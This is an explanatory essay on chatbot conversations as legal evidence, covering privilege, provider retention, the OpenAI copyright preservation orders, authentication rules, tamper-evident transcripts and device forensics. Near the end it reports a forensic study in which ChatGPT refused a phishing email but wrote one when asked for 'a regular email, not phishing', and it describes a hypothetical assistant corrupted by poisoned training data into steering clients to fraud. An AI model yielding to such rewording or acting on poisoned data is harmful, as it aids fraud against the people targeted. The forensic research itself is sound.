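A privilege that covered only what the user typed would protect little, because replies often repeat the user's facts. Anyone who read "Since you moved the money in March, you should tell your lawyer about the second account" would know most of what the user had written. Roth and Wexler make the same point about Heppner's documents, in which Claude's answers presumably revealed the gist of his prompts.

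The law on human lawyers supports the same conclusion. American courts protect a lawyer's advice at least where it would reveal what the client said, and some protect it more broadly. Under the narrower approach, a judge might release a reply that only explained what wire fraud is, but not one that applied the definition to the client's own transfers. Alpha Tech had asked for both prompts and outputs, and Fischer quashed the whole subpoena. Rakoff denied protection to prompts and outputs alike.

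Criminal Rule 16 may not protect the replies, because the defendant did not exactly "make" a reply that software wrote. A court could still protect a reply as part of a document he produced using a tool, or because it discloses his prompt. A literal reading of the rule would expose the replies, which set out the defense strategy more clearly than the prompts do.

A privilege would normally belong to the user, who could give it up. A defendant could offer as evidence a chatbot's reply telling him that his plan was lawful, but he probably couldn't withhold the message in which he described the plan. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, someone who deliberately discloses part of a privileged exchange may have to disclose the rest on the same subject if fairness requires it.

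A broad AI privilege could hurt other defendants. Even if courts accepted Wexler's reading of the Stored Communications Act and the café owner's lawyer obtained a subpoena for the cook's conversation about the burner, the cook might claim privilege. If the privilege covered replies, the owner could not show the jury whether ChatGPT had warned the cook about leaving the burner on.

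## How long replies are kept and who can order them kept longer

The café owner's lawyer could get only what the provider still had, even with a valid subpoena for the cook's conversation about the burner. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase their own copies within 30 days. Police, courts and opponents in lawsuits can sometimes prevent this, but only if they act before the copies are gone.

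### What the companies keep

The table draws on the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for business customers, *How long do you store my organization's data?*; and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). OpenAI's terms for its API, which developers use to build its models into their own products, come from the company's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

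| Kind of chat | OpenAI (November 2026; API terms 2025) | Anthropic (June and July 2026) | Google (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Depends on Google's general retention policy |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts, unless flagged | 72 hours |
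| Flagged or reviewed | Longer if security or the law requires it; no fixed period | Text up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Reviewed chats up to 3 years, disconnected from the account |
| Business | Customer's administrators decide; API logs 30 days | Until deleted; API 30 days | Separate terms |

Companion apps can be vaguer about how long they keep conversations. ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Policy*, an outside analysis, found no specific maximum retention period in Character.AI's privacy policy. The company could therefore keep a conversation for years, but a defendant has no guarantee that it will.

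OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set retention periods for the whole conversation, not separately for messages and replies. Google lists what Gemini generates, including its "thinking steps", separately from what users type, but the same deletion settings cover the whole chat. Replika's *Privacy Policy* puts the messages a user sends and receives in a single category.

A picture that ChatGPT drew could outlast the user's request for it, because OpenAI lets users save files created in ChatGPT separately from the chat, and deleting the chat doesn't delete those files. In the Palisades Fire case, jurors saw Jonathan Rinderknecht's prompts without the pictures. A jury that saw only a picture would be worse off, because it couldn't tell which details the user had asked for.

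Anthropic may delete the text of a flagged chat after two years but keep its safety score for up to five more. A prosecutor who obtained the score in the fourth year would know that software had judged the chat a violation of Anthropic's rules, but nobody could check whether the judgment was right or whether Claude had refused to help.

Some copies are kept in a form that is hard to trace to anyone. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, and Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them. A defendant would probably have to supply the exact wording of a reply for the company to find one of these copies.

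Business customers can also affect how long replies are kept. An employer's retention policy can erase a conversation that an employee wanted to keep, although OpenAI's listing in Slack's app directory gives workspaces a minimum retention period of 90 days. Some developers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI never logs their users' messages or the model's replies. If someone uses an app built this way, only the app's maker or the user's device might have a record. Anthropic has moved toward longer retention for its most capable models. Since June 9, 2026, it has required prompts and outputs from what it calls Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

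### The order to save ChatGPT's outputs

The broadest order to preserve chatbot replies came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their models, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often its replies reproduced or replaced their journalism.

In January 2025, the publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement complained that it was deleting some of its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything" request, citing users' wishes and privacy laws. By May it still had not said whether it would set the deleted data aside without an order. On May 13, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate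 all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

Wang wanted to know whether the deleted logs differed materially from those OpenAI kept, because a difference would skew statistics drawn from the kept logs. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 conversations reproduce a news article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. The remaining logs would include 50 such conversations out of 8,960, or about 0.56 percent, instead of the true 1 percent. Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Criminal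 investigators face the same bias, since people with something to hide have more reason to delete their chats.

Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user without a lawyer, tried to intervene in June. He argued that limiting the order to outputs didn't protect what users had typed, because outputs "inherently reveal, and often explicitly restate, the input questions or topics input". Slashdot's *Judge Denies Creating 'Mass Surveillance Program' Harming All ChatGPT Users* quotes his filing. Wang denied the request on June 20 in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, finding that Hunt had filed late, that he had not stated a claim connected with the copyright dispute, and that the order didn't give anyone's chats to the publishers. She did not have to decide whether outputs restate inputs, but Hunt was right that they often do.

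OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) required the company to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

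OpenAI describes the remaining store as data from April to September 2025. It probably begins before the May order because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still within the 30-day period before permanent deletion when the order came. The store could matter in criminal cases because it may hold conversations that suspects outside Europe believed they had erased that summer. OpenAI says it can use the data only to meet legal obligations. A valid search warrant would arguably create one, but the agreement does not address that.

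### The 20 million logs and the missing half

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of conversations, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected in November. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it came from chats OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, not from the deleted chats it had stored.

Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He relied on three safeguards: a sample much smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. National Law Review reports that he also distinguished ChatGPT users from people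 whose calls were wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), even conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant because they might bear on OpenAI's fair use defense.

The preservation order referred to "output log data", but the sample consisted of conversations. OpenAI also said the May order required it to keep users' chats and content, so it seems to have saved prompts as well as replies. That helped everyone in the case, because outputs alone would not show what prompted any copying. A reply that copies three paragraphs of an article is strong evidence for the Times if the user had asked for the day's news. It is weaker if the user had pasted in the opening and demanded the rest, and OpenAI has accused the Times of manipulating ChatGPT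 into copying.

Keeping only the outputs would not have protected users much either. A reply that makes sense on its own usually reveals the question, and one that reveals nothing, such as "Yes, that would work", is nearly useless without the question. Criminal files usually omit the replies instead, which is even harder to justify, because a record of only the user's messages exposes the most private part of the conversation and leaves out replies that might help the user.

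In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, alleging that it had destroyed evidence by deleting conversation logs and had hidden for two years that it could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported that the company did not immediately respond. These remain allegations. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the copyright claims could be decided without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

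### Preservation letters

Police don't need a judge's order to stop a provider from deleting a conversation. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can ask a covered provider to preserve "records and other evidence in its possession" while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal process. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request, but the request doesn't entitle the agency to see them.

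Officers can use this power easily because the statute doesn't require any particular degree of suspicion. Orin Kerr, a law professor who studies the Fourth Amendment, has argued that making a provider copy an account is a seizure and needs justification. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge of this kind in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), reasoning that the copying did not interfere with the user's access to the account.

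For a defendant, the main problem is that only the government can send one of these letters. His lawyer can ask OpenAI to keep a conversation, but the statute does not require the company to comply. The lawyer would do better to ask prosecutors to send a letter, or to ask the judge for a subpoena. Some companies will cooperate, as Meta did over the Instagram records in the Ayon-Urbano case.

A preservation letter also works only if the Act covers the company, which is unsettled for chatbots. If a court held that the Act didn't cover a provider, neither the duty to obey preservation letters nor the ban on disclosure would apply to it. As with a warrant, it is safest to ask for all content, including outputs, safety flags and deleted branches.

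### The civil duty and Rule 37(e)

People and companies must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a civil lawsuit. In her ruling on Hunt's request, Wang quoted the leading case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), which requires a party at that point to suspend routine deletion and start a "litigation hold".

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies when a party had a duty to keep the evidence, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace what it lost. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling jurors to presume the evidence was unfavorable or deciding the case against that party.

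A 30-day deletion policy that existed before anyone threatened to sue is some evidence of innocent intent. The policy is a weaker excuse once the lawsuit has begun, because the party then knows what it is destroying. When OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end the preservation order, they expressly kept their rights under Rule 37(e).

The rule does little for someone facing prosecution, because it penalizes only parties to civil cases. OpenAI is not a party when a state charges one of its users, and a company generally has no duty to keep evidence for a case it isn't part of until it receives a subpoena or other legal demand. Sometimes a defendant benefits from a duty to keep evidence for another case. OpenAI is defending a civil suit over the shooting at Florida State University, so it has to keep the relevant conversations. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, may want them for his own defense.

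### What the state must keep

The Constitution places few limits on what evidence police and prosecutors can destroy. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), police measured drunk drivers' breath but did not keep the samples. The Supreme Court found no violation. It held that the state must preserve evidence only if it has an "exculpatory value that was apparent before the evidence was destroyed" and the defendant cannot reasonably get comparable evidence elsewhere.

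In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted, which ruined the chance of useful tests. The Court ruled against the defendant, Larry Youngblood, because the clothing was only potentially useful and the police had not acted in bad faith. In 2000, a more advanced DNA test showed he was innocent. His case is a strong argument against making defendants prove bad faith, because the officers' carelessness harmed him as much as malice would have.

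Either decision can apply to a chatbot's replies. If a detective copies the whole conversation and then deletes the reply "Has someone on your staff been walking away from the stove?", the reply's value to the café owner was apparent when it was deleted. If the file becomes corrupted before anyone reads it, the replies were only potentially useful, and the owner would have to prove that the police acted in bad faith. Neither decision requires a provider to keep anything, because the provider is not the state.

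Some states give defendants more protection. Tennessee's highest court rejected the bad-faith requirement in 1999 and told judges to consider how negligent the police were, how important the missing evidence was, and how strong the rest of the case is. Police in England and Wales have a broader duty. A code that accompanies the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires them to follow reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point toward or away from the suspect, and to retain material that may be relevant. An officer who photographed only the suspect's half of a conversation would struggle to show that he had complied.

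### How 30 days can defeat every duty

Suppose the café owner's conversation is still on his phone when his kitchen burns down. He deletes it a few days later because he is embarrassed by his question about the insurance.

| Days after the fire | Event | Effect on the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A detective looks at the phone with the owner's consent, photographs his three messages and hands it back | The police never hold the replies |
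| 5 | The owner deletes the conversation | The provider has up to 30 days to erase its copy |
| 35 | The 30 days end | The provider's copy is gone |
| 41 | Prosecutors charge him and send the provider a preservation letter | The provider has nothing left to preserve |
| 60 | A neighbor hurt in the fire threatens to sue the provider | The provider's civil duty begins too late |
| 120 | The owner asks the judge to dismiss the charges because of the lost replies | The judge will probably refuse |

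A preservation letter on day 10 would have saved the replies until day 100, or day 190 with a renewal. A letter on day 34 might have worked, but 30 days is the maximum time for deletion, and the provider could have finished earlier. Even with a prompt letter, the provider can delete the conversation when the letter expires if police never follow it with a warrant.

The provider would not face penalties under Rule 37(e), because on day 35 it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. The owner might face them, because someone whose business has just burned down should expect a dispute with his insurer. If he later sued for the insurance money, the insurer could argue that he had a duty not to delete the chat.

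The owner's best constitutional argument is that the detective had seen the question about his staff and ignored it. But courts generally distinguish between failing to collect evidence and destroying it, and the police never had the replies. He also deleted them himself. If he had only lost his phone, he would have a more sympathetic case, and he could probably have recovered the conversation by logging in to his account.

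Temporary chats leave even less time to save the replies. The owner asked his questions a month before the fire, and by the time it started, a temporary ChatGPT chat could have disappeared. A temporary Gemini chat would normally have disappeared within 72 hours. If he had run a model on his own computer, no provider would have had a copy to save.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but ordinary chatbots are mostly outside those rules. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the company that provides such a system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the system.

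High-risk systems include AI used by employers to screen job applicants, by banks to assess creditworthiness and by police to evaluate the reliability of evidence. They also include safety components of certain regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about sleeping pills does not become high-risk merely because someone later uses the answer to commit a crime. A chatbot that detectives used to assess a suspect's story could therefore have to keep logs even if the chatbot the suspect had confided in did not.

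Even a high-risk system might satisfy Article 12 without saving every reply. The article covers events that help people trace risks and monitor how the system works, and it lists exactly what a log must contain only for some biometric systems. A record of times, errors and warnings could arguably be enough for some uses.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and policing. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028.

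### Data protection and the duty to delete

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and not to keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. A European provider would find it hard to justify storing every reply forever in case one of its users committed a crime.

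The regulation does not set a 30-day limit. A company can refuse to erase data when European or national law requires it to keep the data, or when the data is needed for legal claims. An American court's order does not automatically count as a legal obligation under the regulation, which helps explain why the treatment of European users was contentious in the Times case.

Article 18 of the GDPR may be more useful to a defendant than the exceptions to erasure. When a company no longer needs someone's personal data, that person can ask it to keep the data but restrict its use, if they need the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. A French suspect could use this right to stop OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT's replies to him, but only if he asked while OpenAI still had a copy.

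### American chatbot laws

American laws on companion chatbots have focused more on safety measures than on records. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires safety procedures and reminders that the companion isn't human. Neither law requires operators to keep transcripts, so an operator could count its crisis referrals accurately and delete the replies that contained them.

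Federal law on child sexual abuse material comes closer to automatic preservation. When a covered provider reports such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, 18 U.S.C. 2258A treats the report as a request to preserve its contents for a year. In 2024, Congress extended that period from 90 days. The provider must also keep any reasonably accessible data that "may provide context or additional information about the reported material or person". A chatbot's reply to a user who uploaded an illegal image, or tried to generate one, fits that description well.

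## What a complete and verifiable record would contain

A provider can preserve a conversation in time and still hand over a record that leaves out the most important reply or that nobody can check. It helps to judge records by three separate standards. A record is complete if nothing relevant is missing, authentic if nobody has changed it, and explanatory if it shows why the model answered as it did.

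A record can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A screenshot of a single reply may be authentic but is probably incomplete. A defendant who types out a whole conversation from memory may leave nothing out, but nobody can confirm that he got the words right. Even a full, unaltered transcript won't show that the app maker had instructed the model to play a violent character.

Few disputes need all three. If prosecutors want to prove that the café owner read a warning about his insurance, they need the words on his screen, the messages around them and some assurance that the text is genuine. They don't need to know why the model produced the warning, because that has no bearing on what he knew, but it would matter a great deal if the neighbor hurt in the fire sued the provider over the chatbot's advice.

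### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Main standard | Question it helps a court answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every message and reply, in order | Complete | What was "Yes, exactly" a response to? |
| Time of each message and reply | Complete | Did the warning arrive before the act? |
| Edited messages and regenerated replies | Complete | Which version had the user read when he typed again? |
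| Deletions and their times | Complete | Did a chat disappear before or after the police called? |
| Attachments | Complete | Which pills did the photo show when the user asked if they were safe? |
| Hashes and signatures | Authentic | Has anyone changed the record? |
| Stored memory | Explanatory | Did the context include a plan from an earlier chat? |
| System prompt | Explanatory | Did the user or the app maker give the model its role? |
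| Model version | Explanatory | Which model should experts test? |
| Settings, such as temperature | Explanatory | How much could the reply have varied? |
| Tool calls and their results | Explanatory | Did a false claim come from a web page the model retrieved? |
| Safety flags and staff reviews | Explanatory | Did a filter cause the refusal, and did the provider have notice of danger? |

Each timestamp needs a time zone. Computer systems often store times in universal time, which is eight hours ahead of California in winter, so a conversion error could make a warning given before a fire appear to have come after it.

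A record meant to explain the model's replies also needs the text the model received, which may differ from what the user typed. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. LM Studio wraps each message in a template before passing it to the model, and the saved chat may not show the wrapped text.

Tool calls matter most when the model is an agent that can search, open files or run programs. The 2026 study *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* examined one such agent, OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines. The study rated the agent's session transcripts as the richest evidence on the computer because they contain tool calls, the state of the context and reasoning traces as well as messages. A reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer, is useful evidence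 of why the model answered as it did, but it may omit whatever influenced the answer most.

### Why rerunning the prompt can't recover the reply

Sending the same message again is an unreliable way to recover a missing reply. Random sampling alone can change the result, as Gizmodo's test of the dumpster question showed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists other things that can change it: the model version, the settings, the random seed, the documents and tools available to the model, and the provider's choice of which model handles a request. The provider may also have updated or retired the model since.

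The context is especially easy to lose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears, from the memory of the processing chips to the training data. They place the assembled context second because it is usually lost when the request ends, unless someone has logged it. An investigator who reruns the user's message without that context is giving the model a different input from the one it originally received.

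A recorded seed, the number that starts the random draws, could in principle be used to reproduce a reply if everything else were identical. But small rounding differences between machines can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

Reruns can still show what a model was likely to write. Suppose an expert has the right version of the model and the full context, runs the message 1,000 times, and gets a warning in 940 of the replies. The odds that the user received a warning are then 940 to 60, or about 16 to 1. If people who get no warning are five times as likely as those who get one to type what this user typed next, the odds fall to about 3 to 1, a probability of 76 percent. The estimate might help a defendant when the model's replies are lost, but it can't recover their wording, and it is useless if the expert had the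 wrong context.

### Authentication under Rules 901 and 902

Federal Rule 901(a) requires whoever offers an item as evidence to give enough proof to support the conclusion that it is what they say it is, according to Crushendo's *FRE 901 Authentication, Identification*, which lists its text of the rule as current in November 2026. This threshold is low because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, and the jury decides whether it is. Florida uses the same test, according to The Evidence Code's *90.901 Authentication Requirement*. FindLaw's *Massachusetts Guide to Evidence* (2025) shows that Massachusetts accepts "confirming circumstances" for digital communications and does not require an expert.

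How much proof a party needs depends on what it claims. An officer who photographed a phone can testify that the picture shows what was on the screen. Proving that ChatGPT wrote those words requires more evidence, since some apps let users edit a character's replies. Proving that the picture includes everything ChatGPT wrote requires still more. Rule 901 does not require a complete record, so a judge can properly admit an authentic fragment.

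Rule 902 lists evidence that a party can authenticate without calling a witness. Rule 902(13), in force since December 2017, covers records generated by an electronic process if a qualified person certifies in writing that the process produces an accurate result. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the rule combines an older way of authenticating a system's output with the certificates companies already used for business records.

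A Rule 902(13) certificate should suit chatbot logs well. Rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for business records, requires information from "someone with knowledge", and a model is not a person. But Joseph points out in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that Rule 902(13) adopts only the form of a business-records certificate, not the requirements of Rule 803(6). An employee of the provider could therefore certify how the logging system works without vouching for anything the model wrote.

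According to an article on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, such a certificate for a computer's record of a USB device must explain how the operating system records the connection, why the result is accurate and how the printout reflects what the computer stored. For a chatbot, the employee would explain how the software writes each message and reply to the log, and how the exported file corresponds to that log. If the export leaves out regenerated replies, the employee should disclose that in the certificate.

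Sometimes a party wants to prove that a reply never existed. A defendant may say that ChatGPT gave him no warning, or prosecutors may say that it gave him no encouragement. Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry as evidence that something did not happen, if the business regularly kept such records and nothing suggests that they are untrustworthy. A log that omits abandoned branches or chats the user deleted is a poor basis for this argument.

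Prosecutors who rely on a reply's absence from the log should expect to call the employee who searched it. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted that a clerk may certify a copy of an existing record without testifying, but noted that a defendant may cross-examine a clerk who certifies that they searched for a record and did not find it.

### Where screenshots and exports fall short

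A screenshot can satisfy Rule 901 if the person who took it testifies that it is accurate. It may still be unconvincing, because anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser before taking the picture. Xing and colleagues add that users can edit exported text without leaving a trace, and that sharing links often lead to pages that can change later. A screenshot also shows only one branch of a conversation, usually without exact times or the model version.

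If the café owner's only record of the question about his staff is a screenshot, and he chooses not to testify that it is genuine, his lawyer has to find someone else who saw the screen or get a matching record from the provider.

Examiners usually verify copied data with a hash. Jeremy W. Richter's *2018 Proposed Changes to Federal Rules of Evidence 803 and 902* (2018) reproduces Rule 902(14), which allows a certificate for data copied from a device or file if "a process of digital identification" authenticates it. The examiner computes the hash of the original and of the copy. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes.

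A hash check fails if someone converts the file first, because saving a chat export as a PDF changes its hash even if the text stays the same. Quartararo (2018), in *Who's Amending the Federal Rules Anyway*, warns that a qualified person must compute the hash when collecting the data and again before trial, and that a client who cuts and pastes his own evidence can't meet this requirement. Quartararo also says that authentication has not been a huge obstacle in practice, so a missing hash will seldom keep the record out of evidence if a good witness is available.

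A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If the café owner altered a reply in his export before the examiner arrived, the altered file would pass every later hash check. To detect the change, someone would need a hash from the time of the conversation.

### How the Verifiable Conversation Transcript works

Xing and colleagues designed the Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT) to create those hashes as the user chats. It also uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

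1. When the server returns a reply, the software combines it with the user's message, any attachments, the time and the model settings. It adds the hash of the previous exchange and computes a new hash from the whole:

   *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ message ‖ reply ‖ settings ‖ attachments ‖ time)

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the items end to end. The first exchange in a chat uses zeros in place of an earlier hash. If the user edits a message or asks for a new reply, the software starts another chain from the same earlier exchange and keeps the old branch in the record. It then combines the last hash of every branch in pairs until one remains, the conversation root, and combines the roots of all the user's conversations in the same way to get an account root. The server signs the account root and the time. The user's device checks that the new root follows properly from the one it last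 accepted, and then signs too.

Because each hash depends on the one before, changing any exchange changes every hash above it, including the root, and neither side can produce the other's signature on the altered root. A court can also check one exchange against the signed root using a short list of hashes, without seeing the user's other chats. In a test account with 100 conversations, the part of this list that linked a conversation to the account root was 256 bytes.

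### A small example

For illustration, a toy hash combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 7 and the second by 3, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. A two-digit number stands for the content of each exchange.

The café owner asks about oil on a burner, and the chatbot asks about his staff (21). He types "Yes, exactly", and the chatbot recommends an automatic shutoff (34). He asks for a new reply, which also mentions his insurer (58). He then asks whether they would pay if nobody knew (47). In a separate chat, which he later deletes, he discusses menus (63). The number 12 stands for the deletion marker and its time.

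| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oil question and its reply | 7×0 + 3×21 = 63 | 63 |
| "Yes, exactly" with the original reply | 7×63 + 3×34 = 543 | 43 |
| "Yes, exactly" with the regenerated reply | 7×63 + 3×58 = 615 | 15 |
| Insurance question and its reply | 7×15 + 3×47 = 246 | 46 |
| Conversation root from both branches | 7×43 + 3×46 = 439 | 39 |
| Menu chat | 7×0 + 3×63 = 189 | 89 |
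| Account root, signed by both sides | 7×39 + 3×89 = 540 | 40 |
| Menu chat after deletion | 7×89 + 3×12 = 659 | 59 |
| New account root, signed by both sides | 7×39 + 3×59 = 450 | 50 |

Suppose someone rewrites the question about the staff, changing the content of that exchange from 21 to 22. Repeating the calculation gives an account root of 66, which does not match the signed 50. If someone instead removes the abandoned reply about the shutoff, the conversation has only one branch, its root becomes 46, and the account root becomes 99.

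The record shows that the deleted chat existed and when its owner deleted it, but it doesn't contain the text, and nobody can work out from the number 89 that he was discussing menus. If he had kept an exact copy with its times and settings, anyone could recompute 89 from it and confirm that the copy was genuine. This would help a defendant whose provider has already erased the original.

The toy hash has only 100 possible results, so a forger could easily find a different text with the same hash. The prototype uses a standard hash called SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same SHA-256 hash.

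A dishonest server could try to show one history to a user's phone and another to his laptop. VCT lets the devices compare their signed account roots directly. If both devices are up to date and their roots differ, the signatures prove that the server showed them different histories. A user with only one device cannot make this comparison.

### Speed, storage and limits

Xing and colleagues tested a prototype on a single computer with an Intel i7 processor. In a nearly empty account, adding, branching or deleting took about 0.3 milliseconds. When they filled an account with 20 conversations and 100 exchanges, each with about 21 KB of text and file details, the same operations took 8.5 to 9.1 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58.3 milliseconds. These figures leave out network delays and the time the model needs to write, which would normally be far longer.

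The hashes and signatures for that account took up 20,896 bytes, or 0.9 percent of the size of the conversations, which totaled about 2.3 MB. They added roughly 209 bytes per exchange, whatever its length. With placeholder exchanges of only 41 bytes, they took up about three times as much space as the text. The test did not cover years of use, and every signed change would add to the total. Even so, storage seems a weak reason for a provider to reject the design.

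VCT has more serious gaps in what it can prove. It shows what the chatbot wrote but not whether it was true. The user's signature comes from a key on his devices, so it can't show who was typing or whether anybody read the reply. A message that gets no valid reply never enters the record, which could matter if a user typed a threat just as the service failed.

VCT is also much better at showing that a record is authentic than at explaining why the model replied as it did. The hashed data includes a model name and temperature, but the design has no separate fields for the system prompt, saved memory, tool calls or safety flags. A provider could add them, but the signature would still prove only that the server reported a particular model, not that the model wrote the reply.

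Users can share selected exchanges from a VCT record, and the recipient can detect any later change to the selection. But the shared copy has no link to the exchanges the user left out, so an excerpt can pass every check and still mislead a jury. The opposing lawyer would still need the rule of completeness to introduce the omitted exchanges.

The security analysis does not cover a user and a provider who cheat together. Their interests will usually conflict, but both might want to remove a reply that gave practical help with a crime. An outsider would need to have kept a copy of the earlier signed roots to expose them.

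Other projects do more for agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) packages an agent's run into a file that an auditor can check offline and replay in several ways. It also lets the operator remove secrets under a signed statement, which could answer a provider's objection that its system prompt is confidential. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) links records of the traffic between agents and signs a receipt for them, but the prototype has no evidence store or controls on access or retention, so a signed record could still be lost before trial.

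### Which model wrote the reply

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access covers the model itself, including its trained weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data. Grey-box access covers logs, system prompts, tool calls and settings, but not the model. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs.

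They illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider can link the behavior to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm can reconstruct events from its logs and rule out some explanations, so it can reach a conclusion with medium confidence. An outside regulator has transcripts and a reported version number but learns that the provider has already updated the model, so the regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why.

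In a criminal case, a defendant with a download of his chats has black-box access. Prosecutors who obtain the full log with a warrant come closer to grey-box access. Normally only the provider has the model, which is the evidence that could best explain a reply. The provider may have reason to avoid finding fault with the model, because someone may later sue the company over that reply.

The regulator in the example lacked what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a model's behavior and the exact version, settings, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. They say investigators need this capability and don't yet have it. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but does not define such a mechanism.

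A provider can change the model behind a version name, so logging the name is not enough. A stronger record would include a hash of the model's weights and settings, which the provider would sign together with each reply. An expert could later use the hash to check that an archived model was the one the provider had identified. Proving that this model produced the reply would also require a safeguard such as secure hardware or an outside auditor. The provider would have to keep its old models too, because an expert could not check the hash against a deleted model.

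Attestation would add little to the case against Kim So-young in Seoul, which depended on what ChatGPT told her. It would help much more in the suits against OpenAI, or when a defendant says a lost reply encouraged him, because experts would know which model to test.

### What examiners recovered from a Windows computer

When the provider has no record of a conversation, the user's device may still hold part of it. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) acted as a criminal on a test computer and then searched it. They asked ChatGPT for a phishing email from an invented bank, and it refused. When they asked again for "a regular email, not phishing", it wrote one.

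The examiners copied the computer's working memory before and after they deleted the ChatGPT app. Both copies contained text from the email, including a malicious link. The computer stayed on throughout, which is essential because working memory normally empties when it loses power. An officer who shuts down a suspect's computer before copying its memory could destroy the only surviving copy of a reply.

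Traces in the Windows registry, a database of settings, survived the deletion and a shutdown. They help prove that someone used ChatGPT on the computer. Captured network traffic showed the machine contacting ChatGPT's servers, but the examiners had to be recording at the time. Neither source can replace the text of a reply. The study did not test encrypted drives, which are common on newer computers.

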